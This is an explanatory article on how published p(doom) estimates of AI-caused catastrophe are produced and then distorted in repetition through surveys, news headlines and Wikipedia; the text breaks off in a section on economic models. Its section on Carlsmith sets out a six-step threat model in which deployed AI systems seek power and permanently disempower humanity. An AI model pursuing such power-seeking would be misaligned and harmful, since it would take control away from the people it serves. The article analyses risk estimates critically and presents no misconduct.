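# How published p(doom) figures circulate and influence later estimates

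## What the most quoted figures measure

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes the term as a common way for people in the AI industry to talk about existential risk, with values from 0 (no risk) to 100 (certain doom).

People who give p(doom) figures differ on what counts as doom. Shendruk takes it to mean human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that other people mean permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future for good, or existential catastrophe, which is wider than either. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. A consistent person must give the wider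 event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, so two people who both say "10 percent" may disagree a good deal if they mean different events.

A p(doom) is a credence, or a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A weather service can check its forecasts by counting how often it rained on the days it gave a 30 percent chance of rain, but nobody can check a forecast of the end of humanity this way. A p(doom) means little unless the reader knows who gave it, which event it refers to, what period it covers and what assumptions it rests on.

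A few of these catastrophe probabilities have become headline figures, which people quote widely without the question that produced them. The best known are 5 percent, 10 percent and one in six. Some are a single author's credence. Others summarise a survey, and the figure can depend on whether it is the median (the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size) or the mean (their average).

Well-known figures may also cause anchoring, in which a number someone has seen pulls their own estimate further than its information warrants. Suppose two friends view the same flat on different days. The agent's brochure gives an asking price of £300,000 on the first day and, because of a misprint, £360,000 on the second. Each friend then estimates what the flat is worth, and the second gives the higher estimate. That is reasonable at first, because a seller usually knows something about the flat.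 But if the second friend learns of the misprint and still gives a higher estimate than the first, the remaining difference is due to anchoring. Someone who hears "10 percent" before forming a view about AI is in a similar position, and how far the figure should move them depends on what it measured.

### A conference in Oxford, 2008

One of the oldest figures still in circulation comes from an informal questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most disasters, participants estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. The medians for superintelligent AI were 10, 5 and 5 percent respectively. The median for extinction from all causes together was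 19 percent.

Among the separate causes of extinction, AI and weapons made by molecular nanotechnology had the highest median estimates, at 5 percent each. The median was 4 percent for wars of all kinds, 2 percent for the worst engineered pandemic and 1 percent for nuclear war. AI was the only cause with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. This suggests that many participants expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone, though medians of separate answers cannot prove it.

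Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros could only have lowered the medians or left them unchanged. They also warn of unpacking bias (people tend to give a higher total when a list splits an event into parts) and the availability heuristic (people overrate the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind). They don't report the number of respondents, all of whom had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. However, the event is defined unusually clearly, as extinction in the strict sense before a fixed date. The question doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligent AI by then, so the 5 percent already allows for whatever chance participants gave that no one would.

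### The surveys of AI researchers

The more famous 5 percent comes from a different and much larger group. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The first two surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the third expanded to six publication venues.

All three surveys included the same question about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100 percent probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was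 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

This is a conditional probability, so a researcher who thought that such machines would never come still had to answer as if they would. The question also sets no time limit and leaves "extremely bad" open to interpretation. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, found the wording ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two questions in 2022 that explicitly name extinction. A third version followed in 2023. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the time limit, and each respondent saw only one.

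| Cause in the question | Time limit | 2022: answers | Median | Mean | 2023: answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10 percent median comes from the question about loss of control, and the 5 percent from the others. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so a consistent person cannot think it more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median is twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual needs to have contradicted themselves. Grace suggested in 2022 that the gap might be due to chance in who received which question,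 since the middle of the distribution lay close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent.

Chance was a reasonable explanation for the gap when each question had about 150 answers, but it is less plausible for 2023, when the same gap appeared with far more respondents. Going by the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, the 3.2-point difference between the two means is roughly 2.7 times what one would expect from chance. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong in the question probably raised the answers. Grace and colleagues regard the results as mostly consistent with each other, which is fair for a rough sense of what researchers believe. But seeing "5 percent" in one article and "10 percent" in another does not mean that researchers grew more worried between the two.

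Neither number is strictly a probability of extinction, either. In its October 2025 *FAQ* on the surveys, AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for severe disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. Some evidence suggests that the share for extinction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in AI Impacts' experience, researchers express concern about those more often than about extinction. The ambiguity limits what one can conclude from the survey, since "disempowerment" may bring quite different scenarios to mind.

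The sample has perhaps drawn more criticism than it deserves. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in the previous year, found about 20,000 email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. Researchers who fear AI may have been keener to reply, but the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and most respondents could earn $50 for taking part, which should have drawn in some of the indifferent. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts, their median on the extinction questions was also 5 percent. A surplus of worried specialists therefore cannot explain the headline number, though it remains unclear how much thought respondents gave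 their answers.

Another complaint is about the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a researcher who had declined an invitation to the 2023 survey objected to how it framed its questions around extinction. Careful recruitment would not resolve this objection, which would apply even to a perfect sample.

### How a median of 5 percent goes with a mean near 15

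Every mean in the table above is well over the median, and two are more than three times as high, because a minority of high answers pulls the mean up. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 80 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 15.3 percent. If the most pessimistic researcher then went from 80 to 100, the mean would rise to 17.3 and the median would not change. An answer can be at most 5 points below this median but up to 95 points above it, so the low answers do not balance the high ones.

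The real answers have this shape. On the "extremely bad" question in 2022, 25 percent of respondents answered exactly 0 and 48 percent answered 10 percent or more. Only about a quarter of the answers, including the median, fall in between. Answers to the 2023 extinction questions are similarly spread out. For the first wording, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. The median is 5 percent, so at most 5 of those points can lie below it, and the most worried quarter of respondents must have answered about 19 percent or higher.

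The two summaries can also move separately. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38, while the median did not move at all. Someone who followed only the median would have missed a fairly large change among the more worried half of the field. (Some of it may come from the wider pool of venues, although Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest.)

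Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on the use. The median gives the view of a researcher in the middle of the field. The mean combines all respondents' credences with equal weight, so a few very high answers can raise it substantially. Later writing presents both as "what AI researchers think". *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, gives the 14.4 percent mean as the researchers' estimate of extinction risk within 100 years. The median of the same 655 answers was 5 percent.

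### Ord's one in six

Ord's figures are his personal estimates. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about one in six, counting every cause, natural and man-made. That total includes a chance of about one in ten from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. Quoting one in six as the risk from AI therefore overstates his estimate of that risk by about two thirds.

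Ord's total is close to the 19 percent from the 2008 Oxford conference, but it covers more outcomes. The conference participants were guessing at extinction, while Ord also counted permanent collapse and other futures in which people survive without prospects. Anyone who gave extinction alone 19 percent would, to be consistent, have to give Ord's wider category at least as much over the same period. In that sense, the median participant was more pessimistic than Ord by more than the difference between the two figures.

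Ord's figures also allow for people taking these risks more seriously as the century goes on. Ord gives a separate estimate for what would happen if everyone carried on as before. Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, and offers them to convey the right order of magnitude. Ord's one in ten and the AI researchers' 5 percent estimate different things, but they are nearly the same at that level of precision.

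### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arrives at a number by a more explicit route. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks one particular story of catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
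2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause damage of, say, more than $1 trillion.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
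6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each claim gets a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true, and the product of the six is the estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

In April 2021 Carlsmith's answer was about 5 percent. A note from May 2022 raises it to more than 10 percent.

A product of six numbers is sensitive to small changes in each. For illustration, someone who gave every step a 60 percent chance would get 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 percent, while 70 percent for every step would give 0.7⁶, or about 11.8 percent. A modest shift of opinion in the same direction at every step can therefore more than double the result. Carlsmith calls the original estimate "highly-unstable" and says the main aim was to lay out the argument for debate, not to push for a specific number.

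The estimate is also narrower than it looks. It leaves out every AI catastrophe that does not follow the six steps, such as one in which people use obedient AI systems as weapons. It stops at 2070, a date Carlsmith chose because many readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. But it does not assume that powerful AI will arrive, because Carlsmith assigns that a probability in the first claim. AI Impacts' oldest question also produced a figure of 5 percent, but the match is close to a coincidence, because that question counts any route to disaster, at any date, and asks respondents to assume that powerful AI arrives.

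### Where the medians stand in 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. The October 2025 FAQ still listed its results as "coming soon", and none appear to have come out since, so the 2023 medians, now three years old, remain the latest published answers to these questions. Other researchers have polled the profession since then, though not always about probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is a policy preference and can't be converted into a p(doom).

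The most useful recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, forecasters with strong records, and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panel members gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. The corresponding figures were 1 and 5 percent by 2050, and 0.08 and 1 percent by 2030.

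Here "5 percent" and "10 percent" refer to yet another event, the death of a tenth of humanity. That is far less than extinction, and it excludes a loss of human control in which nobody dies. Both figures are also conditional, and neither is the experts' overall forecast. They do not show that expert opinion has risen or fallen since 2023. The same experts gave a probability five times as high for 2100 when they assumed rapid progress, which shows how much a single condition can matter.

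Other estimates depend heavily on who is answering. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about 3 percentage points of that to AI, and repeats a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because nobody would be alive to earn points for correctly predicting extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using almost the same wording as the first question in the table of AI Impacts' results. Before the event, the median answer fell in the range of 40 to 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. The organisers had made the question conditional by adding a remark about "unimpeded" development, and they offered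 ranges to choose from, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. But the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event on AI risk are already worried about it.

The newest headline figure also comes from one person. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. CBS News used the number in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The event is as narrow as the one in the 2008 figure, and the period is far shorter than Ord's or Carlsmith's, so the claim is much more alarming than the older versions of "10 percent".

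No two of the main headline figures describe the same event over the same period:

| Figure | Who gave it | Event | Period | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median) | Conference participants, 2008 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Extinction through superintelligent AI | Before 2100 | None |
| 19% (median) | The same participants | Extinction from any cause | Before 2100 | None |
| 5% (median) | AI researchers, 2016, 2022 and 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | No limit | High-level machine intelligence exists |
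| 5% (median) | AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI advances | No limit | None |
| 10% (median) | AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | The same outcome, through loss of control over AI | No limit | None |
| 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI advances | 100 years from 2023 | None |
| 1 in 6 | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years from 2020 | People come to take the risks more seriously |
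| 1 in 10 | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe through unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | The same |
| About 5%, later above 10% | Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe through power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None |
| 2% or 10% (medians) | AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related death of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress |
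| Above 10% | Anthropic's head of alignment science, 2026 (CBS News) | AI kills all humans | Ten years from 2026 | None |

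## How figures change as they are repeated

People usually leave out the event, the period or the assumption behind a headline figure to fit it into a sentence or a slide. Some also change what remains, calling an assumption an estimate or writing "extinction" where the question covered other disasters too. Most of these changes are small and often well meant. For several well-known figures, the published versions show where each change first appeared.

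### An assumption becomes an estimate

The best-documented example comes from climate economics. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, compared the cost of cutting emissions now with damage that might come a century or more later. Such a comparison depends on discounting, which means giving future benefits and harms less weight than present ones. The review argued that people's welfare matters equally whenever they live, and that the only good reason to discount it was that future people might never exist. Its model represented this possibility with an extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year.

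At that rate, the weight on the welfare of people living t years from now is:

weight = (1 − 0.001)^t

At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, which is very low, welfare a century from now counts for about 0.905 times as much as welfare today. But someone who reads the rate as a forecast of yearly extinction risk gets an alarmingly high 9.5 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century (1 − 0.905).

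Ten years later, the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, cited the number in its report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an email from a specialist in risk communication to a Bloomberg journalist, traces how the wording changed within the report. The main text stated that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. A full-page quotation also used "suggested", but its second sentence called the number an "estimate" and said that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

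The Atlantic built an article around this comparison in April 2016, under the headline "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely". Its subtitle left out the "if". Nobody had estimated the 0.1 percent risk used in the comparison, though the arithmetic was sound, and even cautious. About one person in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, or roughly 0.011 percent, so a risk of 0.1 percent would be about nine times as high.

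A critic on Tumblr pointed this out. The Global Priorities Project then published a correction, in which it conceded that the number was a modelling assumption and linked to the critic's post. The project also persuaded The Atlantic to change the article and add a note. But the note contained a new mistake: it described the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year. Taken literally, that is 1 percent, ten times the rate in the Stern Review, and would compound to 63 percent over a century.

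No single step in this sequence looks reckless. "Suggested" was technically accurate, and the report made clear elsewhere that nobody can reliably estimate the yearly risk of extinction. However, publishers print full-page quotations for readers who will not study the rest, and those readers saw the word "estimate".

Figures for more familiar risks also change as they are repeated. In 2004, a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a set of assumptions through a program called FluAid, which returned 2 to 7.4 million hypothetical deaths from a fairly mild influenza pandemic. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the media widely reported this as the number of deaths that the CDC "predicted" from bird flu.

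### Respondents become "AI researchers"

In 2023 a claim about AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk spread through talks, newspapers and podcasts. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* collected several versions. The website of Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the social effects of technology, stated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and Futurism repeated his sentence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times of "over 700 top academics". Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin also used the claim in their popular talk "The AI Dilemma". Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks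 To Mislead You* counted three mentions in the talk and called the claim false.

All of them were citing AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts reports contacting about 4,271 people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2021 and receiving 738 replies. The claim comes from the question about human inability to control AI, which 162 people answered. The median answer was 10 percent, and Sundin reports that exactly 81 answers were 10 percent or higher, so "half" is correct for those 162 people.

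The rest of the claim is less accurate. The question asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but Harris and Tegmark both kept only extinction. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, which makes the claim wrong even for the people who answered. The question about AI advances in general had 149 answers and a median of 5 percent, so fewer than half of those respondents can have answered 10 percent or more. Harari's "over 700" is roughly the number who took part in the whole survey, and only 162 of them answered the question about loss of control.

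Critics focused on the small number of answers. Sundin divides the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and gets a "response rate" of 4 percent. He adds that even among the 738 people who took part, only 22 percent answered. This would be a serious objection if the other 78 percent had seen the question and skipped it, since people who found the idea of extinction absurd might have been the most likely to do so.

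But most participants in the 2022 survey never saw the question, because each received a random selection of questions. AI Impacts gave the two extinction questions to different random groups, and the survey's results page doesn't give the size of those groups. They can be estimated from response rates in the next survey, in 2023. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question in that survey answered it, and that 90 percent answered even the most-skipped question. If the 96 percent rate also held in 2022, about 169 people saw the question about loss of control and about 155 saw the one about AI advances.

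Participants may have left more questions unanswered in 2022. Sundin counts 559 answers to the older question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which is 76 percent of the 738 participants. AI Impacts put that question to everyone in 2023. If it did so in 2022 as well, nearly a quarter of the participants skipped the question or gave up before they reached it. If the same share missed the question about loss of control, about 214 people were meant to answer it and 162, or three quarters, did. Even on this assumption, "4 percent" is a misleading description of how willing people were to respond.

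The small number does make the result less precise. For a random group of 162 people, half of whom give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077

If all 738 participants had answered the question, the share at 10 percent or more could easily have been anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. The 2023 survey then asked the question again and got 661 answers. IFLScience quotes the finding of Grace and colleagues that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents were at this level, depending on the wording. The 51.4 percent must belong to the question about loss of control, because it was the only one with a median as high as 10 percent. With four times as many answers, the share had barely moved. (In the quoted sentence these respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance. That can't be right, because at most half of a group can be above its median. It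 should be "at least".)

The relevant response rate is the 17 percent for the AI Impacts survey as a whole, and many AI researchers were not contacted because they had never published at the two conferences. An accurate version of the claim would be that half of the researchers who answered one survey question gave at least a 10 percent chance that failure to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Nobody used this version, perhaps largely because it is too long for a slide.

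Sundin's better objection is that Harris and the others picked the most alarming of several results. The "extremely bad" question also asked about good outcomes, and Sundin jokes that one might as well announce that AI researchers see a 50 percent chance of paradise. On average, respondents gave 24 percent to an "extremely good" future and 14 percent to an "extremely bad" one. Of the 559 people who answered, 110 thought an extremely good outcome was at least 50 percent likely, and 50 thought the same of an extremely bad one.

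This shows how much the choice of question affects a headline's tone, but it made less difference to the 10 percent claim than Sundin implies. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, notes that nearly half of the answers to this same question gave 10 percent or more to the "extremely bad" outcome. Harris could have made almost the same claim based on 559 answers if he had written "extremely bad" instead of "extinct" and mentioned that respondents were assuming that machines would one day outperform people at everything.

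The claim had a large audience by then. AI Impacts' list of notable citations of the 2022 survey, last updated in May 2023, has ten entries, five of them from the New York Times.

### Medians, means and the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey produced several similar numbers, and some journalists who covered it mixed them up. Gizmodo reported that, according to leading AI scientists, there was a 5 percent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The 5 percent comes from the questions about AI advances in general, not the one about loss of control. Omitting the word "median" also makes it sound as if the scientists agreed on 5 percent, when their answers varied widely.

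IFLScience made a different mistake by calling the 5 percent a "mean prediction", both for extinction at any time and for extinction within 100 years. The actual means were about three times as high.

Grace had already tried to prevent another misreading in her 2023 article, where she explains that a median of 5 percent does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts has since conceded that shortening its results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

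Repetition can also make researchers look less worried than they are. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which one thing worried them most about AI, and 3 percent named existential risk. The survey's response rate was 4 percent, according to AI Impacts. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes the question correctly in its text, but its headline implies that the other 97 percent don't worry about existential risk at all. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still be more worried about misinformation, which is already here.

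### "Existential catastrophe" becomes "extinction"

On 3 May 2023, two news outlets published very different figures from Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) gave that range for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The Independent reported that the "ChatGPT creator" saw a 50 percent chance of AI ending in "doom".

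Christiano had given separate probabilities for several events in a post published a few days earlier. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at around 50 percent. He gave around 20 percent for human extinction as a result of building such AI, and about the same for an AI takeover. These events overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. A reader of the Independent who took "doom" to mean extinction would have thought Christiano's estimate was two and a half times as high as it was.

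Ord's one in six covers catastrophes that leave people alive as well as extinction, but it too has been repeated as the chance of extinction alone. In October 2023, ABC News in Australia asked in a headline whether there was really a one-in-six chance of human extinction this century.

Two news sites explained an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in different ways. At a conference in September 2025, a co-founder of the news site Axios asked him for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei replied that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The article defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets his words more broadly, to include threats to the systems that societies depend on and serious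 misuse of AI.

TechRadar's reading fits better with the rest of what Amodei said, that there was a 75 percent chance of things going "really, really well". The two numbers add up to 100, so if he meant them literally, the 25 percent has to include every future that falls short of very good, and extinction can be only part of that. But he was speaking on stage and may simply have been dividing the future into good and bad outcomes.

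### A range becomes one number

Amodei himself gave the single figure of 25 percent at the conference. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had reported that he was on record with a p(doom) of 10 to 25 percent, so a reader who found "25 percent" in later articles might suppose that a journalist had reported only the top of the range. It is unclear whether Amodei had become more pessimistic or was answering a slightly different question, since "really, really badly" and "doom" need not mean the same thing.

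The same June article has clearer examples. Wikipedia gives the range for Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as roughly 10 to 20 percent, while Axios mentions only that Musk has put the risk "as high as 20%". A few lines later, Axios writes that "the very makers of AI" put the chance at "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5". This omits the top of Amodei's range, one in four. It also attributes the opinion of a few prominent people to everyone who builds AI, much as the 2022 survey respondents had come to be described as "AI researchers".

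People who repeat a figure may drop the words that mark it as an upper or lower limit, so "as high as 20 percent" becomes "20 percent" and "more than 10 percent" becomes "10 percent." Speakers who give a range usually want to show how unsure they are, and a single number hides that uncertainty.

### Wikipedia's table

Many people who want to compare p(doom) values can find them together in Wikipedia's article on the term. In autumn 2026 its table listed 39 people, among them computer scientists, company founders, two technology journalists and a live streamer, with a value for each in a single column. Footnotes and references explain what some of the values mean, and the explanations often change the picture considerably:

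| Person | Value in the table | What the footnote or reference adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Covers any irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of building powerful AI; about 20% for extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | Applies only if someone creates artificial superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | >10% | Human extinction within ten years of 2026 |
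| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9%–99.999999% | Within the next 100 years |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | He has little sympathy for anyone whose odds of an AI takeover are outside this range, if powerful AI arrives very soon |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | >0% | "Big enough to take seriously" |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | About 5–50%, dated May 2025 | The source is an interview from May 2011 |
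| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25%, dated September 2025 | The source is the Axios article that reports 25% |
| Toby Ord | 10%, dated October 2023 | The source is a news article; Ord published the estimate in 2020 |

Karnofsky's entry is the most misleading. In the passage that the footnote quotes, he argued that nobody should be highly sure either way, and he used 10 and 90 percent to mark where he thought unreasonable confidence began. The table presents these limits as his own estimate.

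The date for Legg would also seriously mislead anyone studying how opinion has changed. Someone evidently entered the date they looked up the interview, which moved his answer forward by 14 years. A chart made from the table would make his answer look like a response to the AI systems of 2025, none of which existed when he gave it. For Altman, ">0%" is so vague that it is consistent with the table's entry for Yann LeCun, who dismisses such fears and is listed at below 0.01 percent.

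Wikipedia's editors have been careful with other figures. They give two values for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI. His estimate would be above 50 percent from the arguments alone, but it is 10 to 20 percent once he takes other people's opinions into account. The editors also report the median and mean from the 2023 survey, correctly labelled, and warn that different predictions refer to different outcomes. The risk is that people will copy the column of figures without the footnotes. How often they do so is unknown.

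### A time span or condition disappears

Some later reports of Hinton's lower figure omit its time limit. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, October 2025) reported it as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within the next three decades. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) gave the same range for extinction without a time span. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also gave the range without a time span, but for an "AI-driven catastrophe". A 10 to 20 percent chance over 30 years implies a much more urgent problem than the same chance over all of time.

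Both articles also covered the newer figure of "more than 10 percent" from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger backed him on X. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post, which gives the figure as his personal view and the period as "within the next decade". Hubinger also says in the post that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

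The post is two or three lines long, and reporters could see the original. Even so, it changed in several ways within a day or so:

- Maxwell's headline drops "more than". Her opening sentence adds a condition, that the 10 percent applies "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post.
- CBS News kept "more than 10%" in its headline and left out the ten years.
- Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline. Hubinger's runs until 2036.
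- Briefly's *Shut It Down* describes Hubinger as a former employee of Anthropic, apparently confusing him with Coxon.
- *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's word "personally", but its title turns one employee's opinion into a threat from the company.

The difference between "this decade" and "the next decade" substantially affects the estimate. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger presumably expects the danger to grow as AI improves, which would make the chance by then even lower.

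Other outlets repeated the figure more accurately. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) kept the lower limit, the event and the time span when it passed on a BBC report. Gaydio, a British radio station, also mentioned Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low, and reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, had cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Andy Burnham on the Wednesday calling for an international treaty on AI. The post was then less than a day old, so a politician had used the figure before there was time for much scrutiny of it.

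The figure spread widely partly because of Coxon. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. He suggests that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive. He also mentions the availability cascade, a theory of the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views does not show whether Hubinger is right. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on this episode.

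Readers may also have taken the number to mean something different, even when it was quoted exactly. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate. Gold points out that no field has a record of successfully predicting such events, because no AI has ever caused an extinction. Gold offers no data on what journalists assume, but the complaint resembles what happened to the Stern Review, where people came to treat a number with a limited purpose as a measurement.

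Comparisons with aircraft make this more likely. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. In 2023 people had presented the survey claim similarly, asking who would board a plane if half its engineers saw a 10 percent risk of a crash. Sundin objected that nobody had a plane, or even a blueprint for one. That objection is somewhat weaker now that AI systems are so much more capable. But engineers can check an estimate of crash risk against tests and millions of past flights, and Hubinger has nothing comparable. The comparison captures why people find 10 percent intolerable, but it makes the number seem far better founded than it is.

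### Published figures in economic models

The Stern Review's number went from an economic model into the news. Headline figures can also move the other way, from the news or a survey into a model. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (Economic Modelling, 2026) quotes the Metaculus forecasts of extinction, which shows that such figures have reached academic economics but not that the paper's results rest on them. One of the paper's main conclusions is that even a small existential risk would justify large investments in AI safety, and an argument of that form does not depend on any particular headline figure being correct.

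A model that did rely on one would need more than the number. Economists often work with a risk per year, and they can calculate it from a probability P over T years if they assume that the risk stays constant:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

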